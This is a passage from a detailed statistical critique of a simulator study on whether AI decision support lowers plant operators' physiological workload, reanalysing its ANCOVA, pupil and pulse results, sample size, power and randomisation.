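A simpler method is to subtract each person's baseline and compare the changes. The pupils widened by 0.10 mm without AI and by 0.05 mm with it, a difference of 0.05 mm. Comparing change scores is the same as running ANCOVA with the slope fixed at 1. The true slope is usually lower, because a baseline partly reflects a temporary state. Someone who happens to be nervous during the baseline will have unusually wide pupils, which will tend to return to their normal size whatever happens next. Likewise, a group that happens to start low will tend to rise a little. Change scores treat that rise as an effect of the alarm, while ANCOVA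 allows for it.

When researchers assign people to groups at random, both methods give the right answer on average. If the groups differ systematically at the start, the methods can disagree, and researchers can't tell from the statistics alone which is right.

The formaldehyde experiment has three scenarios, so its model needs more terms:

Y = m + G + S + GS + b × (X − X̄) + e

Y is one participant's value in one scenario, m is the overall average, G is the group effect and S is the scenario effect. GS is the interaction, an additional effect specific to one group in one scenario, such as the AI helping only in the alarm flood. X is the participant's baseline, X̄ is the average baseline, and e is the residual, the part of Y the model does not explain.

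To test for a difference between the groups, ANCOVA compares the variation that the group term accounts for with the leftover variation. It measures both as sums of squares (SS) and divides each by its degrees of freedom (df):

F = (SS of group / df of group) / (SS of residual / df of residual)

For pupil diameter, F = (0.221 / 1) / (1.971 / 84) ≈ 9.4. If the AI made no difference and the model's assumptions held, an F at least this large would occur in about three of every thousand experiments.

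Adjusting for the baseline also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes most of the scatter between people. The baseline accounts for 72% of the variation left after group and scenario in the pupil table, and 88% for pulse. The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between the baseline and the later value. If the values vary about equally at both times, ANCOVA reduces the variance of the estimated group difference to 1 − r² of its uncorrected value, and change scores reduce it to 2(1 − r). With r ≈ 0.85 for pupils, these factors are 0.28 and 0.31. An uncorrected comparison would therefore need more than three times as many people to match ANCOVA's precision, while change scores would have been nearly as precise as ANCOVA.

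ANCOVA assumes a roughly straight-line relationship between the baseline and the later value, with the same slope in both groups. If AI support reduced only large pupils, the difference between groups would depend on the baseline, and a single adjusted difference would misdescribe it. ANCOVA also assumes that the residuals are roughly normal, about equally spread in each group, and independent, which is doubtful when each person contributes up to three values. Mietkiewicz and colleagues print plots that support a straight line and normal residuals, but their tables have no term that would let the slopes differ.

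The AI support also must not affect the baseline. Otherwise the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, or produces a false one.

### What the watch and the glasses recorded

Participants wore an Empatica EmbracePlus smartwatch and Tobii Pro Glasses 3, which have tiny cameras that film the eyes. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), they put both on some minutes before the start to provide a baseline. They kept the watch on throughout and took the glasses off a few minutes after each scenario.

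Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared pupil measurements from two windows. The baseline window ran from the start until the first critical alarm, while the plant still seemed normal and participants were watching it. The alarm window ran from then until that alarm ended. For EDA, they used the breaks between scenarios as the reference. These breaks lasted about ten minutes, and participants spent part of them filling in questionnaires, so they were not fully at rest.

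The watch also recorded movement and breathing, both of which affect pulse and EDA, but the ANCOVA tables adjust only for the baseline. Heart rate variability is among the paper's keywords, but the only heart measure in the results is pulse rate.

About a quarter of the possible observations are missing. Forty-one people in three scenarios would have given 123, but the analysis used 93 for pulse and temperature and 91 for pupils. These counts are the residual degrees of freedom plus the seven numbers the model estimates (the overall average, the slope, one group effect, two scenario effects and two interaction effects). The 93 observations probably come from 31 people with complete watch data. Eye tracking is also missing for the first 20 of the 92 participants in the whole experiment.

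### Four measures, one significant difference

The paper reports these averages and labels those for pupils, pulse and temperature "adjusted means". The EDA values are ratios, so 1.4 means 40% higher than during the breaks.

| Measure | Group | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | Comparison | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.62 |
| | AI | 3.30 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Pulse (beats a minute) | Comparison | 82.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
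| | AI | 74.2 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| Skin temperature (°C) | Comparison | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| | AI | 32.1 | 32.5 | 32.6 |
| EDA (ratio to breaks) | Comparison | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| | AI | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

The tests gave the following p-values:

| Measure | Difference between groups | Difference between scenarios | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 0.0029 (F = 9.41) | 0.768 | 0.849 |
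| Pulse | 0.148 (F = 2.13) | 0.021 | 0.837 |
| Skin temperature | 0.633 (F = 0.23) | Below 0.001 | 0.950 |
| EDA | 0.288, 0.468 and 0.375 in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Pulse failed one of the assumption checks. Levene's test, which compares how widely values vary within each group, found unequal spreads in scenarios 1 and 3. The researchers therefore used robust standard errors, which remain usable when the spread is unequal.

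The EDA data failed the checks for ANCOVA altogether, so the researchers divided each participant's average in a scenario by their average during the breaks and compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test (also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test). This test ranks all participants from lowest to highest and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. Because it uses only the order, a highest ratio of 6 counts the same as a highest ratio of 2, and a few extreme values cannot decide the result.

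Extreme values probably explain why the printed EDA averages look so different even though no test came near significance. In scenarios 1 and 2, the comparison group had the higher average, and its values departed strongly from a normal distribution. In scenario 3, the same was true of the AI group. Very low skin conductance during the breaks could have produced extreme values in a few people by inflating the ratio.

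The paper's statements about EDA also contradict one another. According to one sentence, the AI group had lower EDA in scenarios 1 and 3 and higher EDA in scenario 2. According to the printed averages and a later sentence, the group's EDA was lower in scenarios 1 and 2 and higher in scenario 3. The discussion describes "consistent but non-significant trends" in heart rate and EDA, but in both versions the direction of the EDA difference changes between scenarios.

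Abbas and colleagues scaled the data from the same experiment differently and averaged over scenarios. They found higher EDA, higher skin temperature and a lower pulse in the AI group. They suggest that decreased parasympathetic activity lowered the heart rate, but less parasympathetic activity would raise it. A simpler reading is that EDA in this experiment is too noisy to distinguish the groups.

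### The printed means do not fit the tables

The differences between the groups are not the same size in the averages as in the ANCOVA tables. The following check is not in the paper and uses only its printed figures.

If two groups of about equal size differ by d, each observation's group average lies d/2 from the overall average. Over N observations, the group sum of squares is therefore about

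SS = N × (d/2)² = N × d² / 4

Solving for d gives the difference each table implies, which is √(4 × 0.221 / 91) ≈ 0.10 mm for pupil diameter and √(4 × 56.63 / 93) ≈ 1.6 beats a minute for pulse. The table compares these with the gaps between the printed means, averaged over the three scenarios.

| Measure | Gap between printed "adjusted means" | Gap implied by the ANCOVA table | F in the paper | F if the printed gap were the adjusted one |
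|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 0.27 mm | 0.10 mm | 9.4 | About 72 |
| Pulse | 8.3 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute | 2.1 | About 61 |
| Skin temperature | 0.78 °C | 0.05 °C | 0.2 | About 66 |

If the printed means were adjusted, all three measures would have shown overwhelming differences between the groups, but the paper reports non-significant results for pulse and temperature.

The formula is approximate. When the groups' baselines differ, the group sum of squares shrinks because the model attributes the variation shared by group and baseline to the baseline. But this could hide a true gap of 8.3 beats only if participants' baseline pulse predicted their group almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.98. The robust standard errors could also change the implied figures somewhat, but they are very unlikely to change them by a factor of five.

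The likely explanation is that the printed means do not refer to a common baseline. An analyst can easily make this mistake by using the model to predict each participant's value at that participant's own baseline, then averaging the predictions within each group and scenario. Because this model has a free term for every combination of group and scenario, these averages exactly equal the raw averages, so they are unadjusted even though they look like adjusted means.

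This remains an inference, but another pattern in the figures supports it. Adjusting for a single baseline per person shifts a group's three scenario averages equally, which changes the gap between groups but not how that gap varies across scenarios. The pulse gap varies between 7.4 and 9.0 beats, which implies an interaction sum of squares of about 10, and the table gives 9.4. For temperature, the implied value is 0.025 and the table gives 0.022. For these two measures, the printed means and the tables therefore differ only in the size of the gap between groups. For pupils, the interaction doesn't match (about 0.09 implied, 0.008 in the table), as expected if each scenario had its own baseline window.

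If the inference is right, most of each gap existed at baseline, when the AI group's average heart rate was already about 7 beats a minute lower than the comparison group's and their pupils were at least 0.17 mm smaller. Groups of about 15 people can differ this much by chance. The researchers had earlier counted the lower heart rate as evidence of reduced workload without correcting for baseline, but nearly all of the difference was probably there before the participants had any alarm to deal with.

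The pupil difference remains after the adjustment, but it is only 0.10 mm, compared with 0.27 mm between the printed means. The larger difference would be roughly the response to holding three digits in memory, while the smaller one is between the responses to holding one digit and two.

### Other reasons for smaller pupils

Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the pupil result "strong evidence for decreased cognitive load". Lower load is a reasonable guess, since the AI took over much of the diagnosis. The data also give it some support, since Abbas and colleagues found that participants who had more alarms tended to have both larger pupils and higher NASA-TLX scores, and the AI group had fewer alarms. But several other causes could produce a difference as small as a tenth of a millimetre.

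The AI group's baseline was measured with AI support already in place. The suggestion box was on their support panel from the beginning, and the software could name the fault before the alarm sounded. A participant with AI may therefore have spent part of the baseline window reading a diagnosis, while a participant without it watched a plant that seemed normal. If this widened the AI group's pupils by 0.1 mm at baseline, and both groups' pupils were the same size during the alarm, ANCOVA with a slope of 0.75 would estimate that the AI group's pupils were 0.075 mm smaller than expected. The AI would have moved mental effort from after the alarm to before it, but this would be counted as a reduction.

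The AI group's pupils were probably smaller at baseline, not larger, which makes a strong effect of this kind less likely. Such an effect is still possible, because chance differences between the people in the two groups could hide it. Recording the baseline before the panel appeared, while everyone looked at the same screen, would have avoided the problem.

Light could also account for the difference. During the alarm, the AI group looked mainly at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. If the box was a little brighter than the procedure list, that alone would make the AI group's pupils smaller. Under the Moon–Spencer formula, a rise in brightness of about a quarter, from 10 to 12.6 candelas per square metre, shrinks the pupil by 0.1 mm. The baseline can't correct for this effect, because participants looked at different things before and during the alarm.

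The alarm window also differed in length between participants, because it closed when the alarm cleared and the AI group cleared alarms faster in scenarios 1 and 2. For example, a participant without AI might spend four minutes diagnosing the fault, with a pupil of 3.6 mm, and four minutes waiting for the pressure to recover, with a pupil of 3.3 mm, for an average of 3.45 mm. A participant with AI who had the same pupil sizes in each phase, but diagnosed the fault in one minute and waited for four, would average 3.36 mm, although both worked equally hard while diagnosing. In this example the AI shortens the diagnosis, which is a real benefit, but doesn't make it easier.

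This explanation fits scenario 3 badly, because the AI group was not significantly faster there, yet the difference in pupil size was about as large as in scenario 1. Plotting pupil size second by second from the alarm would show whether the groups differed during the diagnosis.

The comparison may leave out some of the best performances. Abbas and colleagues classified a recovery as optimal if the participant dealt with the fault before the alarm went off. Such a run would have no alarm window and so no pupil value to analyse. Early warnings from the AI would make these runs more common in the AI group, and the participants who remained in the analysis would be those who had more trouble with the fault. The true benefit of the AI could then be larger than reported.

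The questions that tested situation awareness may have widened some pupils too. Amazu and colleagues report that the comparison group got these questions at set times, while the AI group got them right after particular actions. Explaining aloud why an alarm went off takes effort, and that effort fell inside the alarm window only for participants who had not yet cleared the alarm when the question came.

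Disengagement is the most worrying alternative, because an operator who has stopped thinking about the plant also has small pupils. Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's eyes rested longer on each spot and made shorter, slower movements. They suggest that these participants saw the task as "less demanding or engaging", but a less demanding task and a less engaging one would have very different consequences for safety.

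Within the AI group, participants who strayed furthest from the AI's suggested values tended to have smaller pupils, lower SPAM scores and longer recovery times. Small pupils went with poor performance, as they would in people who had lost interest or given up. The correlation between pupil size and straying is weak evidence, because Abbas and colleagues do not list it among those that survived their correction for multiple tests. Still, it shows that small pupils in this experiment were not a reliable sign that a participant had the plant under control.

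The AI group's lower SPAM scores also suggest disengagement, but the two groups answered different questions. The AI group also performed as well as or better than the other group on most measures, so total disengagement is unlikely. The data would fit a milder form, in which participants let the software do the diagnosis and kept just enough attention on the plant to carry out its instructions.

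Lower frustration might explain the result without any change in mental effort, because the AI group reported less frustration and emotional arousal widens the pupil. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in their results section that the AI may reduce both workload and emotional arousal, but their abstract and conclusion mention only cognitive load. EDA reflects arousal more directly than pupil size does, so it should have helped to separate arousal from mental effort. It showed no significant difference, but the measurements were so erratic that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

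Ratings of mental demand and effort did not differ significantly either. The AI support may have reduced mental effort by an amount too small for participants to notice. It is equally possible that the pupils differed because of the screen, the timing or the participants' mood. An experiment would distinguish most of these possibilities if it showed the comparison group a dummy panel of the same brightness and then had the AI recommend a wrong action in one scenario.

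### Bodily measures and scenario complexity

The scenarios differed in difficulty, so the experiment also provides a second test of whether bodily measures follow workload. According to Amazu and colleagues, the researchers varied complexity through the number of alarms and task steps. If the measures followed workload, from scenario 1 to scenario 3 the pupils should widen, pulse and EDA should rise, and skin temperature should fall.

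None of the four measures followed this pattern in both groups. Pupil size did not differ significantly between scenarios. Pulse did, but in the wrong direction. In both groups it was highest in scenario 1 and 2 to 3 beats lower in scenario 3. Mietkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless write that the result indicates "higher complexity leading to increased pulse rates". The suspected error in the adjusted means doesn't affect this comparison, which is between scenarios within each group.

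Skin temperature rose by about half a degree over the session. Strain should have lowered it, so the rise more likely came from something that changes with time, such as skin warming under a watch that participants wore for well over an hour. EDA rose in the AI group and fell in the comparison group.

The fixed order of the scenarios could hide an effect of complexity. People are often tense at the start of an experiment and calm down as they get used to it, which would lower their pulse just as the tasks get harder. Pupils tend to shrink as people tire, which could have cancelled out any widening in scenario 3. The lack of a scenario effect is therefore weaker evidence against the pupil measure than it first seems.

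The way the researchers measured pupil size may also have hidden the effect of the alarm flood. The alarm window covers only the first critical alarm. Abbas and colleagues defined a separate window for the flood, from the second critical alarm to the end of the run, so the 2025 comparison may leave out some of the busiest minutes of scenario 3. The baseline could also have reduced the measured difference if participants were already tense before the alarm because they expected another fault.

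Mietkiewicz and colleagues take the absence of a significant interaction to mean that the AI reduces workload however complex the situation is. With so few participants, it only shows that they did not detect a difference in the AI's effect between scenarios. Their abstract describes a positive effect on cognitive load "particularly during complex scenarios", but their tables give no reason to think that the AI helped more when the task was harder. The largest gap in their printed pupil means is in scenario 1, the simplest of the three.

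## How much a study of about 40 operators can show

The p-value of 0.0029 for pupil size is valid only if the 91 pupil values in the analysis were independent and participants were randomly assigned to use the AI or not. The values were not independent, and it is unclear how participants were assigned to their groups.

The calculations below use the sums of squares printed in the paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues but do not appear in it. They are therefore approximate, and anyone with the raw data could do them exactly.

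### How many people the result rests on

The experiment recruited 92 people, about half of whom were in the two groups that matter here. Abbas and colleagues report 23 and 25 people in these groups, which adds up to 48, but give the total as 47. The comparison of bodily measures lists 41 people, but the number of observations suggests that only 31 of them had complete watch data.

The pulse result is therefore probably based on 31 people. The 91 pupil values must also come from at least 31 people, and could come from a few more if some people have no pupil value for a scenario.

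Missing data do little harm when the reason is unrelated to the outcome, such as a flat battery. They bias the comparison when people with unusual values are more likely to be missing, and more so in one group than in the other. After the baseline adjustment, pupil values have a standard deviation of about 0.15 mm within each group. Suppose a quarter of the AI group is missing. For this loss alone to create the adjusted difference of 0.10 mm, the missing people's pupils would have to be 0.4 mm larger on average than those of the rest of the group, which is more than two and a half standard deviations. If the comparison group had also lost a quarter of its members, and those people had small pupils, a gap of 0.2 mm between missing and remaining members in each group would be enough. Selective loss could therefore have inflated the result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

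It is also unclear who the remaining 41 people were, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues give them the same average age (25) and standard deviation (5.4) as all 92 participants. Those figures probably describe the full sample.

### Three scenarios from one person

Someone who reacts strongly to the first alarm, because they are anxious or find the simulator hard, will probably also react strongly to the second and third. Three values from that person therefore give less information about the effect of AI support than one value from each of three people. If a person's three values were identical, the second and third would add no information.

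The statistic that captures this is r, the correlation between a person's values in different scenarios after the model has adjusted for group, scenario and baseline. The average of three observations that each have variance σ² has the variance

σ² / 3 × (1 + 2r)

If the observations are independent, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/3. The factor 1 + 2r is called the design effect. For m observations per person it is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the printed F of 9.41 by this factor, and treating the analysis as one of 31 people, gives a rough corrected p-value:

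| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent observations the 91 are worth | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1 | 91 | 9.4 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 57 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 46 | 4.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 35 | 3.6 | 0.07 |

The result stops being significant at the usual 0.05 level when r is above about 0.6.

The paper's tables don't give r, but we can guess it from the pupil data, where the baseline correlates at about 0.85 with the later value. If any two recordings of the same person correlate that strongly, and the model used a single baseline for each person, r would be 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.46, and p would be about 0.035. If each scenario had its own baseline, as seems likely for the pupil, the same assumption gives an r of only 0.07 and a p of about 0.008. The true r is probably higher than 0.07, because some people's pupils react more than others' to every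 alarm. The repeated measures alone therefore probably don't overturn the pupil result, but they raise its p from 0.003 to somewhere between 0.01 and 0.04.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues checked independence with a plot of the residuals, which scattered around zero without a pattern. Such a plot can show a curve or a drift, but it can't show that three points belong to the same person unless those points are marked.

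Process control studies often collect many observations from few people. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* compares a computer model of an operator with 110 tasks performed by 11 people, about ten each. If r, the correlation between tasks done by the same person, is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 110 tasks would give about as much information as 20 independent ones.

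### The model that would settle it

A mixed model estimates r from the data instead of assuming that it is zero. It adds one term to the ANCOVA:

Y = m + G + S + GS + b × (X − X̄) + u + e

The new term u is a person's own offset, the amount by which that person's pupils exceed or fall short of the prediction in every scenario. The residual e now contains only what varies from one scenario to the next. The model estimates how much the offsets vary between people (σ²ᵤ) and how much the residuals vary (σ²ₑ), and the correlation follows:

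r = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ)

The model then compares the difference between the groups with the variation between people, which is the right comparison because each person was in only one group. People with one or two usable scenarios can stay in the analysis. With about 31 people, the analyst needs a small-sample correction because the standard test gives too many false positives.

Anyone can try this, because Amazu and colleagues have put the data on Zenodo, a public repository. The files include the watch data, the questionnaires, a log of every alarm and valve adjustment, and eye-tracker recordings, which are missing for the first 20 participants. An analyst would need the eye-tracker manufacturer's software to extract pupil diameter from the recordings, and the alarm log to find where each window begins and ends.

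There is also a processed file, but it can't be used to estimate r because Abbas and colleagues averaged each participant's values over the scenarios. Averaging is a good way to avoid counting each person three times, and it is simpler than a mixed model, but it discards the variation between scenarios needed for the estimate. They also rescaled the values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, which removed the original units of millimetres.

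### Several measures, several chances

The four bodily measures have the same multiple-testing problem as the NASA-TLX ratings. With four independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 18.5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 for each measure.

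The reported pupil result passes this test easily, but with the design effect included, it passes only if r is below about 0.16. With a more realistic r, the pupil difference would be significant as a single test but not after correction for the other three tests.

The number of tests to correct for is debatable. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested skin conductance separately in each scenario, so they made six comparisons between the groups, which would give a threshold of 0.0083. Abbas and colleagues examined many more variables from the same experiment and used a threshold of 0.0019, which corresponds to 26 tests. The pupil result (p = 0.0029) would not meet that threshold, even before allowing for repeated measures. But the Bonferroni correction is too strict when measures rise and fall together, as several of these do.

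The p-value for pupil diameter would need no correction for the other measures if the researchers had chosen the pupil as their main measure before they saw the results. But their paper's stated primary objective is to quantify changes in cognitive load and stress "through comprehensive physiological monitoring", which does not single out any measure. Abbas and colleagues had also reported in 2024 that the AI group in this experiment had smaller pupils, so the 2025 test put a p-value on a pattern that members of the same team had already seen in the same recordings.

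The researchers also had choices to make within each measure. They could have compared the pupil's peak instead of its average, ended every alarm window after a fixed number of minutes, or divided by the baseline, as Abbas and colleagues did for the eye measures, instead of using it as a covariate. Different choices even reversed the direction of the difference in skin conductance, which was higher in the AI group in one analysis and lower in two of the three scenarios in the other. Even without meaning to, an analyst who sees the data before making these choices will tend to find the version that gives a favourable result the most sensible.

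Preregistration removes most of these choices. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that specifies the main outcome, the time windows, the rules for excluding recordings and the statistical model. They may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results they predicted. Amazu and colleagues did describe part of a plan, in which they compare each group only with the one before it, which means comparing the AI group with the group that had on-screen procedures. This prevents them from picking the most favorable comparison among the four groups.

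If the data already exist, an analyst can instead run the analysis with every reasonable combination of windows, corrections and exclusions and report how many show smaller pupils in the AI group. If nearly all do, the finding depends little on the choice of analysis.

Further papers from the same experiment can't replace a replication, because they use the same participants and so carry over any chance differences between the groups. One of them, *Managing the unexpected* by Amazu and colleagues, compares the behaviour and performance of the four groups and uses stepwise regression, which adds or removes predictors one at a time according to how well they fit.

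### What 20 against 21 people can detect

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result when an effect of a certain size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with one value each, the smallest difference they can detect with that probability is about

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where d is in standard deviations, the typical spread between people in the same group. For 20 and 21 people this gives 0.87, and a correction for small samples brings it to about 0.9. For 31 people in two nearly equal groups it is about 1.0. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. An effect of half a standard deviation, which they call medium, would reach significance in only about one experiment in three with groups of 20 and 21.

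Adjusting for the baseline makes smaller differences detectable. Pupil diameter within a group has a standard deviation of about 0.29 mm, so 0.9 standard deviations is 0.26 mm. With the baseline adjustment, three scenarios each and an r of 0.5, 31 people could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 mm. That is half as large, but still larger than the 0.10 mm that the experiment found.

When an experiment with low power produces a significant result, it usually overestimates the effect. Under the same assumptions, the standard error of the pupil difference is about 0.046 mm, so a difference has to reach about 0.093 mm to be significant. If the true effect of the AI were 0.05 mm, about one experiment in six would produce a significant result. The estimates from those experiments would all be at least 0.093 mm, nearly double the true effect, and would average about 0.12 mm. The other experiments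 would show no significant difference and might never be published.

The reported difference of 0.10 mm is just above the threshold. The true effect could be 0.10 mm, or it could be smaller, with chance inflating the measured difference. A single experiment can't tell these apart, so it is safer to treat 0.10 mm as an optimistic estimate.

### What "not significant" leaves open

Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups, but that is not enough to conclude that the AI affected only the pupils. A 95% confidence interval shows why, because it gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers construct it so that 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

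For pulse, the sums of squares imply an adjusted difference of about 1.6 beats a minute with a standard error of 1.07. The interval is

1.6 ± 1.99 × 1.07

If the AI group still had the lower pulse after adjustment, its true pulse could be anywhere from 3.7 beats per minute lower to 0.6 higher than the comparison group's. With r at 0.5, the interval widens to from 4.7 lower to 1.5 higher.

Both intervals include zero, so the effect is not significant. But the interval for r = 0.5 also includes a drop of 3.8 beats per minute, and the shorter interval only just excludes it. Fallahi and colleagues found a difference of that size between rest and a busy period among Iranian operators they recorded at work. The experiment therefore can't rule out that AI support lowers heart rate by that much.

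The skin temperature result is more informative. The adjusted difference is about 0.05 °C, and even with r at 0.5 the interval excludes differences of more than about a third of a degree. A researcher who had decided beforehand that only a change of at least half a degree would matter could fairly conclude that the AI had no effect large enough to matter. To claim that there is no effect, a researcher has to name the smallest difference that matters and show that the interval excludes differences that large in either direction.

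The interval for the effect on pupil diameter, calculated from the printed table, is 0.03 to 0.16 mm. If r is 0.5, the interval is about 0.01 to 0.19 mm, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to about the size of the pupil's response to holding two digits in memory.

The experiment also doesn't show that the pupil is a more sensitive measure than the pulse, even though only the pupil result was significant. The groups differ by about 0.64 residual standard deviations for the pupil and 0.30 for the pulse. The 0.34 gap has a standard error of about 0.3 if the two measures are unrelated, so it could easily be chance.

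### Who ended up in which group

A randomised experiment supports a causal conclusion because chance spreads every characteristic over the groups, including those nobody thought to measure. It isn't clear from the papers that participants were assigned to groups at random. In their data article, Amazu and colleagues write that they divided the participants, and the design description has only one sentence on randomisation, which says that the participants in each group were "randomized based on the time of day". This could mean that people were randomly assigned to groups within each time slot. It could also mean that the groups already existed and the researchers only spread their sessions over the day. That would keep effects such as afternoon sleepiness or morning coffee from being concentrated in one group, but would leave open how people got into the groups. The same article mentions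 20 people per group, although dividing 92 participants equally into four groups would give 23.

The measurements can't settle the question. If the printed means are unadjusted, as the sums of squares suggest, the AI group's pupils were about 0.20 mm smaller at baseline and its pulse was about 7 beats per minute lower. If 31 people were allocated at random, a pupil gap that size would arise in about one experiment in sixteen and a pulse gap that size in about one in five. These gaps are a little unusual but don't show that anything went wrong.

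How people got into the groups does affect the size of the result, however. If the 0.20 mm gap arose by chance, part of it was temporary and would have shrunk anyway, so ANCOVA's figure of 0.10 mm is right. If the AI group's pupils were smaller for some lasting reason, such as sessions in a brighter room, the whole gap would have persisted during the alarm. The correct comparison is then between the groups' changes from baseline, which puts the AI's effect at only about 0.07 mm. With r at 0.5, that difference would no longer be significant.

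The open data could also help with this. Participant numbers follow the order in which people took part, so an analyst can check whether the AI group's sessions were bunched in one period. A letter before each number indicates the institute. Amazu and colleagues refer to running the experiment at two institutes, though they list only Turin as the location of the data. If sessions took place in two rooms with different lighting, the analyst would want to compare pupil diameters within each room.

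The people who trained the participants also knew who would have AI support. This matters little for pupil diameter, since software calculates it, but it could have influenced the training, which differed between groups.

All participants were volunteers, and most were students who answered a flyer. The experiment therefore estimates the effect on young people with about half an hour of training, who may gain more from a suggested action than licensed operators would. Recruiting more students would narrow the confidence interval but would not bring the estimate closer to the effect on professionals. Abbas and colleagues call the sample relatively small and non-expert, and want to repeat the work with real operators in other industries.

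### How large an adequate trial would be

For two equal groups, 80% power and the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. For a difference of half a standard deviation, this gives 63, or 64 after the small-sample correction, so the trial needs 128 people. If it also records a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the outcome, the requirement shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.7², which is 0.51. Then 33 people per group are enough.

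The pupil data allow a more specific estimate because their baseline correlated at about 0.85. The table shows how many people each group would need for three possible sizes of the true effect. The calculations use the scatter in the printed table, with r set at 0.5 for the last column.

| True difference in pupil size | People per group, one scenario each | People per group, three scenarios each |
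|---|---|---|
| 0.10 mm (the adjusted estimate) | 37 | 25 |
| 0.07 mm (the estimate from changes) | 75 | 50 |
| 0.05 mm (half the adjusted estimate) | 147 | 98 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so a trial planned around an exaggerated estimate will be far too small. Adding scenarios helps less than adding people. If one person's results in different scenarios correlate at r = 0.5, three scenarios per person give as much information as 1.5 independent observations, and no number of scenarios can give more than 2.

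A trial also has to allow for lost recordings. If a quarter of the participants drop out of the analysis, as happened here, getting 33 participants with usable data per group means recruiting 44, or 88 in all. The formaldehyde experiment recruited 92 but spread them over four groups. With two groups, it would have had enough people to detect a difference of 0.10 mm, but not 0.05 mm.

Researchers would need fewer people if everyone worked both with and without the AI, because each person would serve as their own comparison. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two conditions, about 21 people in total would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But a participant who has just watched the AI diagnose the nitrogen failure will recognise that failure the next time, even without help. The researchers would therefore need pairs of equally difficult faults with different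 causes, and half of the participants would have to start with the AI and the other half without it.

Professional operators are harder to find than students, but a trial of this size is possible. Noah and Rothrock recruited 48 operators from one oil company. Two or three such companies, using the same simulator and screens, could supply the calculated sample of 66.

Whether operators notice a wrong recommendation matters more for safety than a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in pupil diameter. But yes-or-no outcomes like this one require more people, because each person provides so little information. A trial would need about 62 people in each group to distinguish a group in which 90% catch the error from one in which 70% do.
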